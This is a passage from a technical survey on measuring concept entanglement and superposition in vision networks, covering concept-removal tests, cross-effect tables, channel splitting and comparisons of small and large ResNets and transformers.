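A larger intervention removes a concept entirely. The analyst removes each concept individually, ranks the concepts by how much accuracy falls, then removes them cumulatively in that order on a fresh set of images. If accuracy falls much faster than it does when random directions are removed, the network relies on the extracted concepts. The concept directions can come from a factorisation such as CRAFT or from labelled examples.

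A concept's measured importance depends on how the analyst removes it. In the example with overlapping writing directions, a head of strength 2 and a body of strength 1 gave the activation vector (2.6, 0.8). Subtracting two heads leaves (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly the body. A common shortcut erases everything along the head's writing direction and leaves (0, 0.8). Measuring the head along its reading direction then gives −0.6 instead of 0, so the shortcut exaggerates the head's importance to any class that uses this reading.

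As with completeness scores, random directions are a weaker baseline in a wider layer. Removing ten of them eliminates an average of 2% of the squared activation in a layer with 512 channels, but 0.5% in one with 2,048. The analyst can correct for this by choosing random directions that account for as much variation as the concept directions do, or by fitting directions to shuffled labels.

Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, ran a similar test with channels instead of directions. Shu turned each channel's activation back into an image and ranked the channels by how much of that image's energy fell on the tail in one photograph of a Birman cat. Shu then used this ranking to remove channels for every Birman test photograph. With 70% of the channels removed, the average probability of "Birman" was 0.61 when the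 tail channels went first, 0.83 when the order was random and 0.88 when the tail channels went last. The tail channels clearly matter for recognising Birmans, but the drop in probability doesn't show that they represent only the tail.

In another experiment, Shu removed channels at random and trained a new linear classifier on the rest. With 98% removed, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 75.1% for ResNet-50 and 49.5% for ResNet-18. The remaining 2% was 41 channels in ResNet-50 but only 11 in ResNet-18, which also reached 75.1% when it kept 52 channels. Removal curves for networks of different widths should therefore show the number of remaining channels as well as the percentage. Retraining the classifier measures what information is left in the activations. To find out what the original network uses, the analyst has to leave its later layers unchanged.

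### A cross-effect table

A fall in accuracy can't show whether two concepts are separate. Removing "head" might lower accuracy because the network needs that concept, or because the removal also damaged "body". Erogullari and colleagues had the second problem when they subtracted their ordinary timestamp direction, which made VGG16 much less accurate on photographs without timestamps.

A cross-effect table records these side effects directly. The analyst strengthens concept i by a fixed amount at one layer, runs the rest of the network, and records the average change in every class score and in the reading of every concept j at a later layer. The analyst needs to read the concepts at a later layer because the change at the edited layer is only the dot product of a writing direction and a reading direction, which is another measure of geometry. In a ResNet, the analyst could edit the end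 of the third stage and read the concepts at the end of the fourth.

The numbers in this table are invented. Suppose the analyst raises each concept by one standard deviation of its natural variation.

| Network and change (invented numbers) | Head reading | Body reading | "Beagle" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, more head | +0.8 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| Small, more body | +0.2 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Large, more head | +2.0 | +0.5 | +2.4 |
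| Large, more body | +0.5 | +2.5 | 0.0 |

For each network, the first two columns form a two-by-two table, with the intended effects on the diagonal and the side effects off it. The side effects are +0.4 and +0.2 in the small network and +0.5 in both directions in the large one. All effects are stronger in the large network, so its larger side effects don't necessarily mean that it is more entangled. As a share of the intended effect, the side effect of changing the head is 0.50 in the small network and 0.25 in the large one. For changing the body, it is 0.20 in both. By this measure, the large network separates the concepts better when the head changes and equally well when the body changes.

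The class column shows whether a side effect matters. In the large network, adding the body concept raises the head reading but leaves the beagle score unchanged, so some other contribution to the score must offset the increase. A side effect on a later reading can also be a reasonable inference, since a dog's head is good evidence of a body nearby. A row for random directions of the same length would show how much any edit of that size changes the readings. The edits should also keep activations within their normal range. For example, subtracting a concept can push channels below zero, but ReLU outputs are never negative.

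### Features that look separate but act on several concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, built such a table for language models. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and used sparse autoencoders to extract features from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most features responded to only one of these concepts, although each concept was spread over many features. The features therefore looked well separated when judged only by what activated them.

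The researchers then chose the feature with the most influence on each concept, set it to five times its maximum value in a middle layer, and used classifiers to read all the concepts in the final layer. Changing one feature often affected several concepts. Mueller and colleagues calculated a selectivity score by dividing the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on the others. In the 2025 preprint, the average score was between 0.25 and 0.33 in eleven of twelve settings and 0.62 in the other. At a score of 0.30, the side effects add up to 3.3 times the intended effect. For a feature such as "positive sentiment", which could affect eight values of other concepts, each side effect would average about 0.4 times the intended effect. The classifiers probably did not cause these side effects, since each performed at chance when tested on the other concepts.

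Setting a feature to five times its maximum is an extreme change, and smaller edits might have fewer side effects. The result also comes from language models, so we can't use it to estimate how common the problem is in image classifiers. Still, it shows that we can't predict the effects of changing a feature from its apparent specificity alone. The larger model was no more selective in most settings, but the two models also differ in design and training data.

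When Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² between 0.93 and 1.00). They conclude that the features act on separate parts of the activation space. The additivity makes combined edits predictable, but it is weak evidence that the directions don't overlap, because effects also add up whenever the later layers respond in a roughly linear way, even if the two directions are nearly parallel.

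### Splitting a mixed channel

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of a channel's mixed responses in the layer before it. Channel 1660 in the last convolutional layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. For each class, they calculated how much every channel in the previous layer contributed to this response. The two sets of contributions had a cosine similarity of 0.47, so the clock and cauliflower responses came largely from different inputs.

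The incoming weights of channel 1660 can be divided into those that matter mainly for clocks (A), those that matter mainly for cauliflowers (B) and the rest (S). Hesse and colleagues replaced the channel with three new ones that use the weights A + S, B + S and S. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives

(A + S) + (B + S) − S = A + B + S

This is the original channel, so the network's output stays the same for every image. Across all the channels they split, each new concept channel responded on average at 114% or 125% of the original strength to its own class, and at −9% or −21% to the other class. The third channel's average was close to zero.

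In these cases, the concepts mix when the weights add separate signals together. A shortage of channels in the mixed layer is an unlikely cause, because the last layer of a ResNet-50 block expands 512 channels to 2,048. The concepts had largely separate inputs in the narrower layer and mixed in the wider one.

But the method can only find mixing of this kind. Hesse and colleagues count a channel as polysemantic only if its two lists of contributions have a cosine below 0.5. If clocks and cauliflowers had shared channels a layer earlier, the lists would be similar and the method would treat the channel as having a single concept. It also relies on class labels, so it can't separate a dog's head from its body when both occur in the same classes.

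The split also shows that two networks can give identical outputs for every image while one has more polysemantic channels than the other. So we can't determine whether a network confuses the concepts when it makes a decision by counting these channels.

### What clearer concepts cost

Other extraction methods replace the original activations with an approximation, so when an intervention changes the output, reconstruction errors may be part of the cause. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) compared how clear the extracted concepts were with how faithfully each method preserved the network. They measured clarity by how well a single concept predicted a unit's activation across many images. Their own method, *DUNE*, extends the exact splitting of channels to cases without class labels. It groups images by which inputs drive a unit, then divides the unit's weights among new units that add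 up to the original.

The table gives clarity and ImageNet accuracy for DINOv2 ViT-B/14, a transformer, and ConvNeXtV2-Base, a convolutional network. The first three methods are types of sparse autoencoder.

| Method | DINOv2 clarity | DINOv2 accuracy (%) | ConvNeXtV2 clarity | ConvNeXtV2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 10.5 | 84.3 | 18.2 | 86.7 |
| BatchTopK | 30.0 | 82.1 | 29.8 | 86.7 |
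| Matching Pursuit | 31.8 | 82.9 | 33.0 | 86.7 |
| Archetypal | 33.0 | 81.3 | 19.1 | 86.7 |
| DUNE | 34.1 | 84.3 | 18.5 | 86.7 |

In DINOv2, the autoencoders made the units much clearer but lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3 percentage points, while DUNE matched their clarity without lowering accuracy. In ConvNeXtV2, the convolutional network, the autoencoders lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and DUNE barely improved clarity on this measure, although it did best on another, which compares the images that activate a unit most. The autoencoders failed to capture 15–26% of the variation in ConvNeXtV2's activations, but that variation apparently mattered little for choosing the class.

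Reconstruction errors could still matter in some convolutional networks, since a small network might use the missing variation more than a large one does. Mueller and colleagues avoid most of this problem by adding the reconstruction error back after each edit, so the activations stay exactly the same when nothing is edited.

Bağcı and colleagues also tested side effects by trying to remove one object from the captions that an image-captioning model wrote. In DUNE's best setting, the target object disappeared from 69% of the captions, but only 56% of the other objects in the original captions remained. This was the best balance of any method they tried.

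### Shared content that later weights cancel

A channel that responds to many things may do no harm if the class weights cancel what the channels have in common. Shu argues that deep convolutional classifiers work this way. The evidence comes from the same method of turning channels back into images, which traces a channel's activation backwards through the frozen network and adjusts only the signal's scale and offset along the way.

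Each channel's resulting image showed the whole scene, but the images differed in texture, colour and emphasis. For each photograph, Shu measured how much of the energy across the channel images came from a single shared pattern. The average was 77.4% for ConvNeXt-Base on photographs of birds and 95.9% for ResNet-50 on photographs of pets. Scrambled and random controls reached at most 15.2% and 19.7%. The gap between the two networks can't be attributed to size, because they also differ in design and were tested on different photographs.

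If B is the shared scene, C_i is how strongly it appears in channel i, and δ_i is what remains, the image for channel i is C_iB + δ_i. Combining the channels with the weights w_i of one class gives

B Σ w_iC_i + Σ w_iδ_i

The scene cancels out if positive and negative weights make the weighted sum of the channels' scene components, Σ w_iC_i, equal zero. Suppose one channel contains 10 units of scene and 1 unit of "dog's ear", and another contains 10 units of scene and no ear. Their patterns have a cosine similarity of 0.995, but weights of +1 and −1 remove the scene and leave only the ear.

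Shu found signs of this cancellation in ConvNeXt-Base. When Shu combined only the channels with positive weights for the correct class, 42.5% of the energy fell on the bird. The share was the same for the channels with negative weights, but combining all the channels raised it to 72.2%. The same analysis of a transformer did not show this gain.

These measurements come from reconstructed images, which may exaggerate how much the channels share. The method starts from a channel's whole grid, whose receptive fields together cover the picture, so any channel's reconstruction is likely to show some trace of the full scene. The training also adjusts the scales and offsets so that the combined channel images resemble the photograph. Without that training, the reconstructions barely resembled the photograph. The evidence for cancellation would be more convincing if changing the background in real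 photographs altered most channels but left the class scores almost unchanged.

If the account is right, a shared channel is not a defect in itself, and counting shared channels could reveal entanglement that doesn't affect the network's decisions. The account also makes removal tests harder to interpret. In the ear example, the two channels together contribute 1 to the class score. Removing the second channel, which carries no ear signal, raises the contribution to 11. The channel would look very important to the class, but only because it cancels the scene signal.

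Cancellation can also fail on unusual images. When Shu corrupted the input photographs, the background became more prominent in the class reconstructions and accuracy fell. The corruption could have caused each change separately, but an inspector should still repeat the cross-effect tests on corrupted images and unfamiliar backgrounds.

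## What comparisons of small and large networks have found

No published study seems to have trained one family of convolutional networks at several sizes with the same recipe and measured how much their concept directions overlap. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* uses suitable networks, ResNets of different widths and depths, but it compares whole layers. Studies of individual concepts mostly count mixed channels or ask people to interpret them. Their larger networks usually also differ from the smaller ones in design or training.

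### One ResNet at three widths

Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2021) made the cleanest comparison of network widths in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs*. They trained ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, at its normal width, a quarter of that width and four times that width. The last stage had 512, 128 and 2,048 channels respectively, and the number of layers stayed the same.

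They measured how pairs of small image regions work together. For regions i and j, and a set S of other regions left visible while the rest are masked, the interaction is

Δ = v(S, i, j) − v(S, i) − v(S, j) + v(S)

where v is the network's output when only the listed regions are visible. If an eye alone adds 1 to the dog score, a snout alone adds 1, and the two together add 3, then Δ is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. The same pair can help each other in one context and interfere in another. The "disentanglement" score D captures this by dividing the absolute value of the summed interactions by the sum of their absolute values. For a pair with interactions of 2, 1 and −1 in three contexts, D is 2/4 = 0.5. It is 1 if every interaction has the same sign.

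Wider networks usually had weaker interactions and a higher D. Cheng and colleagues think that narrow networks have too few filters and so have to learn generic interactions that many classes share, while wide networks can learn a few interactions that consistently support a particular class.

This agrees with the prediction that extra channels give concepts more room, but D doesn't measure whether concepts are separate. For example, a network's dog score might be 1 when both the head and the body are visible and 0 otherwise. The interaction between the two parts is then 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 in every context, so D is 1, even though the network never responds to either part alone. If a network instead adds separate evidence from the head and the body, the two parts don't interact, and the pair contributes nothing to D. A wider network could therefore get a higher D by merging parts.

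D also rose when Cheng and colleagues kept the standard number of channels in each layer but used larger filters, up to 11 by 11 pixels instead of 3 by 3.

### Counting channels that match named concepts

The 2017 study that introduced Network Dissection compared architectures by counting detectors, the channels that matched a labelled concept. ResNet had detectors for the most distinct concepts, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This order does not follow network size. GoogLeNet has more layers than VGG-16 and twice as many channels in its last convolutional layer, but ranked below it. VGG-16 has by far the most parameters of the four, but ranked second.

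The same study also widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels and replaced the large fully connected layers after it with simple averaging. The new network recognised scenes about as accurately as the old one and had detectors for a larger number of concepts. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 channels, did not significantly increase that number. Perhaps only a limited number of concepts help with recognising scenes, or perhaps AlexNet's earlier layers, which stayed the same, limited how many concepts the network could detect. Removing the fully connected layers could account for part of the first increase.

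In the same work, the researchers applied a random rotation to the activation vectors of an AlexNet layer, so that every new channel was a mixture of the old ones. No information was lost, since a later layer can undo a rotation, but the number of concepts with a detector fell sharply. A rotation also leaves the angle between any two directions unchanged. If the directions for "dog's head" and "dog's body" had a cosine of 0.3 before the rotation, they still have a cosine of 0.3 afterwards. The number of concepts with a detector can therefore fall sharply without any change in how much the concept directions overlap.

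In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) note that the count is also limited to labelled concepts. A larger network that used its extra channels for unlabelled patterns would not get a higher count.

### Asking people about single channels

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people could predict a channel's responses, which avoided the need for the list of labels. The task was much like the earlier one for ResNet-50 and VGG16, in which people see strongly activating and contrasting examples and choose between two new images. The study tested 84 channels or similar units from each of nine networks, and about 30 people judged each unit. After quality checks, 76,000 responses remained.

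The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. When the examples were photographs, people scored around 80%, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer did worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the study. Training on 400 million images instead of about 1 million did not help either.

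Only one pair of networks in the study by Zimmermann and colleagues comes close to testing width within a family, ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50. The study found no practically relevant difference between any of its networks, including these two. But in PyTorch's versions, the last stage of both networks outputs 2,048 channels, so comparing them is a weak test of whether more channels in that stage help.

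The study could also have missed a modest benefit. A difference counted as practically relevant only if it was at least 10 percentage points. In the pilot, the standard deviation of scores across channels was 15 points. With 84 channels per network, that gives a margin of error of about 4.5 points on the difference between two networks, before any correction for multiple comparisons.

A network could have many polysemantic channels and still score well on the task. For example, if a channel responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, its examples may show both. Someone who has to choose between a cat and a landscape will correctly pick the cat.

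The task also tests only the extremes of a channel's behaviour. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated it with less extreme new images, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply, even though these images still activated the channel more than almost all other images did.

### A baseline that differs between networks

Some participants may have succeeded by elimination, without understanding what the channel responded to. Colin and colleagues tested this by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the channel's range, which provide almost no information about it. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32.

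The new baselines reversed the ranking of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 had the higher original score, at 83% compared with 80%, but it was 23 points above its new baseline, while ViT-B/32 was 27 points above its own. There is no such correction for the comparison between ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50. Their baselines may be similar because the networks are similar, but this is a guess without a measurement.

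### The same task without people

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a model that measures how similar two images look. The model compares each new image with the two sets of examples and estimates the probability of choosing correctly. These estimates, averaged over each network, had a correlation of 0.98 with the human scores from the earlier study. They then applied the method to more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants.

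Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. However, the automated version copies the original task, so its baselines may also differ between networks.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel sorted convolutional and linear layers into five groups by relative width and found that wider groups had higher average scores, with a correlation of 0.94. They see this as a hint that adding width might make networks more interpretable and adding layers might not. But five averages are weak evidence, and relative width mostly compares layers within the same network. In a ResNet, the widest layers are also the latest, and later layers generally had higher scores too, apart from dips near the start and at the end. They mention depth as a possible confounder, but their analysis does not separate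 its effect from that of width.

They also tracked a ResNet-50 during training. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then declined over the remaining 99 passes while accuracy rose. They tentatively suggest that the network first learns detectors for colours and simple shapes, which people find easy, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, a small network could score higher than a large one because it has learned less, even if its concepts were no more separate.

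### Learned concepts in a small and a larger transformer

Colin and colleagues extracted concepts with sparse autoencoders and gave people two new tasks, to avoid the problems with single channels and forced choices. In one task, participants saw examples of a concept, with heatmaps showing where it was active, and clicked where they expected to find it in a new picture. In the other, they described the concept in words. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

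All six networks were vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained on labelled images. They make a useful size comparison because they have the same number of layers, but ViT-B's activation vectors contain 768 numbers and ViT-S's contain 384. The other four, all the same size as ViT-B, were foundation models, which are general-purpose networks, and were trained with other objectives.

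| Score | ViT-S | ViT-B | Four foundation models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating the concept (chance is 50) | 80.3 | 86 | 71–79.7 |
| Fit between description and images | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.253–0.266 |
| Agreement between descriptions | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433–0.458 |

People located ViT-B's concepts better than those of ViT-S, which is half as wide, and agreed slightly more about what they were, but their descriptions didn't fit the images any better. Differences in training mattered at least as much as doubling the width. On location, ViT-B scored about 6 points higher than ViT-S and 6 to 15 points higher than foundation models of its own size. The scores showed no relation to how well the networks did on other visual tasks.

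Another possible cause of the gain from ViT-S to ViT-B is the difference in autoencoder size. The autoencoder for ViT-B could represent 7,680 concepts and the one for ViT-S only 3,840, so the larger autoencoder may have split broad concepts into narrower ones that are easier to locate.

A concept can also be easy to locate without being separate from others. A concept that covers both a dog's head and body is easy to click on and name. It would do well on every score in the table, even though it is the kind of merged concept that a study of entanglement needs to find.

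For convolutional networks, the method is more useful than the numerical results because it selects concepts using the same 559 images for every network and measures location scores from a common chance level, and neither step depends on the architecture. In the earlier experiments, ResNet-50 and VGG16 differed on learned concepts but not on single channels, which is another reason to test learned concepts in ResNets of increasing size.

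### Polysemantic channels in ResNets

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* comes closer to measuring entanglement in ResNets. For each channel, it collects the images that activate the channel most and uses DINOv2, one of those foundation models, to turn each image into a vector. Clarity is the average cosine between these vectors. For polysemanticity, the method divides the images into two groups and measures how far apart the groups are. Redundancy is the average similarity between each channel and the channel most like it. The clarity and polysemanticity scores each correlated with human judgements at above 0.74.

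Among standard ImageNet networks, ResNet-18 tended to have higher polysemanticity and ResNet-101 higher redundancy. The researchers suggest that a narrow network may have too few channels to keep concepts separate, while a wider one has enough to store similar concepts several times. The two networks differ in block type, number of layers and width, so this comparison can't show which of these differences matters.

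In a smaller experiment, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 were trained in the same way on 26 ImageNet classes. The last stage of ResNet-50 is four times as wide as that of ResNet-34, but the two networks also use different blocks. The table lists polysemanticity scores under several training conditions.

| Training | ResNet-34 (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 classes, standard | 91.9 | 89.6 |
| 26 classes, no random cropping or flipping | 89.7 | 85.5 |
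| Two classes, animals and objects | 85.3 | 87.1 |
| 26 classes, strong penalty on activations | 67.0 | 87.7 |

Whether a larger network's channels are more or less mixed depends on the task and the training. The wider network's channels were slightly less mixed with standard training, but slightly more mixed when there were only two classes to tell apart. A penalty that pushes activations towards zero made a far larger difference than size did, but almost entirely in ResNet-34, which ended up more than 20 points below ResNet-50.

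The gap under standard training is also small compared with how much a single network's score can vary during training. In a longer training run, ResNet-50's score moved between 85.9% and 90.1% across checkpoints, while ResNet-34's stayed between 91.5% and 92.3%. ResNet-50 scored lower at every checkpoint, which is some evidence of a real difference, but the size of the gap depends a lot on when training stops. Establishing the difference would require several runs from different random starts.

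Redundancy under standard training rose from 84.3% in ResNet-34 to 88.9% in ResNet-50. The extra channels may hold near copies of existing concepts, but the measure is also biased towards higher scores in wider networks. It is based on each channel's similarity to its closest match, which is chosen from 2,047 other channels in ResNet-50 and only 511 in ResNet-34. If similarities followed a bell curve, the closest match would by chance alone be about 3.4 standard deviations above average in ResNet-50 and 3.0 in ResNet-34. Calculating the score for random sets of 512 ResNet-50 channels would remove this bias.

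The study's VGG results don't fill the gap. It describes a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet as having several polysemantic channels, but its VGG-13 was trained on only the 26 classes, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of depth. The VGG-13 result shows that a narrow layer need not be more polysemantic. The network's last stage has 512 channels, like ResNet-34's, but its polysemanticity was only 83.3% under standard training.

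Training also made a difference between two ResNet-50s. The newer one, which was trained longer and was more accurate, had clearer channels and some more specific concepts. The older network used the same mop-like concept for "mop" and "Komondor", a dog whose white coat looks like a mop, while the newer one had a concept specific to the dog. This fits the earlier finding that the training recipe changes how many concepts MCD needs to explain a ResNet-50. However, longer training doesn't always make channels clearer. On the 26 classes, ResNet-34's clarity fell from 45.7% after about 40 passes through the data to 43.3% after 400.

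The Komondor example also raises a question about what should count as entanglement. The shared concept may represent a single visual pattern, the long white cords found on both dogs and mops. A score based on the similarity of the images' DINOv2 features could still label it a mixture because dogs and mops are different objects.

### Predicting one network's concepts from another

Rather than scoring each network separately, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, test whether the concepts of one network can be recovered from another. Their method, RSVC, has four steps:

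1. Use CRAFT to extract ten concepts per class from each network.
2. Run the same image crops through both networks.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts how strongly a concept is present in one network from the channels of the other, with a penalty that favours using few channels.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

One test of the method used two ResNet-18s trained to identify birds. For the first network, a pink square appeared on 70% of the training pictures of a duck called the common eider, so the square was a useful clue. For the second, it appeared on half the pictures of every species, so it was useless. The first network had a concept for the square. The second network's activations could not predict that concept (the correlation was near zero), although they predicted other concepts well.

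The method was then applied to several pairs of ImageNet networks, including ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 and the small transformer ViT-S with the much larger ViT-L. In these two pairs, most concepts had a correlation above about 0.6, which suggests that small and large networks share most of their concepts. A few in each pair had lower correlations but still mattered to the decisions of the network they came from. The ResNets also had many poorly predicted concepts that hardly affected their decisions.

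A high correlation doesn't mean that two networks separate their concepts equally well. In the earlier example, reading directions could recover the strengths of the head and body exactly, even though the two concepts' writing directions had a cosine of 0.6. RSVC would give these concepts the same perfect score as perpendicular ones.

Kondapaneni and colleagues used a linear formula to predict a ResNet-50 concept for the class "barbell" from ViT-S. The concept responded to hands and arms lifting weights, but the prediction was too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures of people around gym equipment. ViT-S apparently had no separate concept for hands lifting weights that the formula could pick out. ResNet-50 and ViT-S have different architectures, but the same analysis of errors could show whether ResNet-18 confuses ResNet-50's "dog's head" concept with the dog's body.

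Such a test would need to account for network width, because predictions from ResNet-50 can draw on 2,048 channels and those from ResNet-18 on only 512. Kondapaneni and colleagues also predict each network's concepts from its own channels, which gives a useful baseline. But they always extract ten concepts, and they acknowledge that differences in reconstruction error between networks may explain some of their results.

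### Very small networks

If a shortage of channels causes overlap, the smallest networks should show it most clearly. *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues, 2025) examines designs for phones and other small devices, particularly networks below 1.5 million parameters. Some newer designs do surprisingly badly at this scale. On ImageNet, a MobileNetV1 with 1.3 million parameters reached 63.7% accuracy, while a MobileNetV3 with 1.6 million reached only 58%. At around 2.5 million parameters, the two designs were almost equally accurate.

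The researchers suspected that the newer designs rely on interference, their term for the overlap between features that share dimensions. They tested this by adding a function that should make sharing harder and measuring how much accuracy fell. The function is SoLU, which multiplies each channel's value by its softmax, a share of the total that strongly favours the largest values:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

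With two channels, the values (3, 1) have softmax shares of 0.88 and 0.12. SoLU multiplies each value by its share, giving (2.64, 0.12), which keeps most of the larger value and removes most of the smaller one. The values (2, 2) have equal shares and become (1, 1), so a signal spread evenly over both channels is halved. Hollard and colleagues applied SoLU at the end of each block, followed by layer normalisation, which rescales the values across channels.

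One study compared three block designs inside the same overall network. All three use depthwise filters, which process each channel separately. The inverted bottleneck of MobileNetV2 and V3 expands the number of channels, then applies these filters. The ConvNeXt block applies them before expanding. The sandglass block of MobileNeXt also applies them at the original width, then narrows the layer and widens it again. Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes.

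| Block design | Accuracy loss with batch normalisation (%) | Accuracy loss with layer normalisation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted bottleneck | Nearly 50 | 17 |
| Sandglass | 42 | 4 |
| ConvNeXt | 6 | About 1 |

Hollard and colleagues conclude that inverted bottlenecks depend on interference, that depthwise filters should work at the block's original width, and that batch normalisation makes interference worse. Replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation cut the loss in the sandglass block from 42% to 4%, a bigger difference than between any two of the three designs with layer normalisation. The ConvNeXt comparison does not isolate the effect of normalisation, because the version with batch normalisation also used ReLU.

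But a loss of accuracy is only indirect evidence of interference, because SoLU suppresses any signal spread over several channels, whether or not it overlaps with another. In the first two-channel sketch, the directions for the head, (1, 1), and the body, (1, −1), were at right angles. Applying SoLU turns them into (0.5, 0.5) and (0.88, −0.12), which have a cosine of about 0.61. So SoLU can create overlap between two previously separate concepts, at least before the layer normalisation.

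The study's measurements fit this explanation. It measured overlap as the normalised dot product between features, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. In the ordinary MobileNetV3, most features were close to orthogonal, with values between 0 and 0.5, and adding SoLU brought them closer together. ConvNeXt's features were also mostly orthogonal, but it lost only about 1% of its accuracy, while MobileNetV3 lost nearly 50%. MobileNeXt with batch normalisation had closely aligned features in more than half of its layers, and it lost 42%. The amount of overlap in the original network therefore doesn't predict the loss of accuracy.

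Hollard and colleagues interpret the MobileNetV3 result differently. They think the network depends on small amounts of interference as well as its stronger features, and that SoLU removes that interference. That is possible, since many small overlaps can add up, but telling the two explanations apart would require measuring the overlap between known concepts before and after adding SoLU.

They also built a new block, called NoDepth, which uses layer normalisation, applies depthwise filters at the original width and keeps all the expanded channels through a bypass. On ImageNet it matched MobileNetV1 at the smallest sizes and did better than MobileNetV2 and V3. NoDepth changes several things at once, so reduced interference may not be the reason for its accuracy. The study tested several sizes but reports mostly average losses for each design, so it can't show whether interference falls as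 a network grows.

### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the result from each study that comes closest to a comparison of sizes.

| Study | Change in size | Measure | Result in the larger network or wider layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | ResNet-18 at a quarter, one and four times normal width | Consistency of interactions between image regions | Usually higher |
| Network Dissection | AlexNet's last convolutional layer, 256 to 2,048 channels | Number of named concepts with a detector | Higher up to 768 channels, then level |
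| Zimmermann and colleagues | ResNet-50 to Wide ResNet-50 | People's predictions of channel responses | No relevant difference |
| Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel | Relative width of layers in 835 networks | Automated version of the same task | Higher, but mixed up with depth |
| Colin and colleagues | ViT-S to ViT-B (transformers) | People's ability to locate and describe concepts | Better location, similar descriptions |
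| *SemanticLens* | ResNet-34 to ResNet-50 | Polysemanticity of channels | Slightly lower with standard training, higher in two other conditions |
| Kondapaneni and colleagues | ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, ViT-S to ViT-L | Prediction of one network's concepts from the other | Most concepts shared, no measure of separation |
| Hollard and colleagues | Small networks of several designs | Accuracy lost after adding SoLU | Large differences between designs, no clear trend with size |

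## Comparing the network's concepts with human parts

The measures so far compare a network's concepts with each other. Researchers can also compare them with the parts people recognise, using annotators' outlines of heads, wheels and other parts. This comparison can reveal merged concepts, as well as split concepts, where several concepts share a single part. But a mismatch doesn't by itself show that the network entangles concepts, because the labels, the photographs and the extraction method can all produce one.

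### From a concept to a matched part

Three datasets have suitable outlines of parts. PASCAL-Part has them for photographs of everyday things such as people, animals, vehicles and bottles. PartImageNet has outlines for 40 kinds of part. PartImageNet++ covers ImageNet photographs and has different parts for each class, such as a head, body, tail and paws for a beagle. It is the closest fit for ResNets trained on ImageNet, but its pictures come from ImageNet's training set, which a larger network may have fitted more closely than a smaller one.

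The matching has four steps:

1. Calculate how strongly a concept is present at each position in the grid, and enlarge the result to the size of the picture.
2. Turn this map into a region, either by applying a threshold or by giving each position to its strongest concept.
3. Compare the region with the outline of every part.
4. Repeat the comparison with outlines that are deliberately wrong, to see how much agreement arises by chance.

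Both options in step 2 can distort the result. With a low threshold, every concept covers most of the dog, so the concepts look merged. If each position is assigned only to its strongest concept, a stronger "dog" concept can hide a weaker "head" concept. It is best to use the same rule for every network and check that the result holds under a different rule.

The usual score for step 3 is intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Net2Vec also used it. Small parts score low on a coarse grid. Each cell in a ResNet's final 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 pixels, so a dog's eye measuring 20 by 20 pixels can have an IoU of at most 400/1,024, or 0.39, with any region made of whole cells.

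*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) gets finer maps by running a vision transformer on 16 copies of a picture, each shifted by a different multiple of 4 pixels, and interleaving the outputs into a 56 by 56 grid. The transformer moves in steps of 16 pixels. A ResNet's final grid has steps of 32 pixels, so it would need 64 shifted copies to reach the same spacing.

### A head hidden inside a body

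IoU can hide the merging of two parts into one concept. Suppose a dog's body covers 8,000 pixels and its head covers 2,000. A merged concept covers 7,500 pixels of the body, 1,900 of the head and 600 of the background. A separate body concept covers 7,000 pixels of the body, 100 of the head and 400 of the background.

| Measure | Merged concept | Separate body concept |
|---|---|---|
| IoU with body | 0.71 | 0.82 |
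| IoU with head | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Share of body covered | 94% | 88% |
| Share of head covered | 95% | 5% |
| Purity | 80% | 99% |
| Normalised mutual information | 0.00 | 0.47 |

With a threshold of 0.4, the analyst would label both concepts "body". If the merged concept is the only one on the dog, the analyst would also report that the network has no concept for the head, even though that concept covers nearly all of the head. The share of each part that a concept covers makes this problem obvious, so analysts should report it alongside the IoU.

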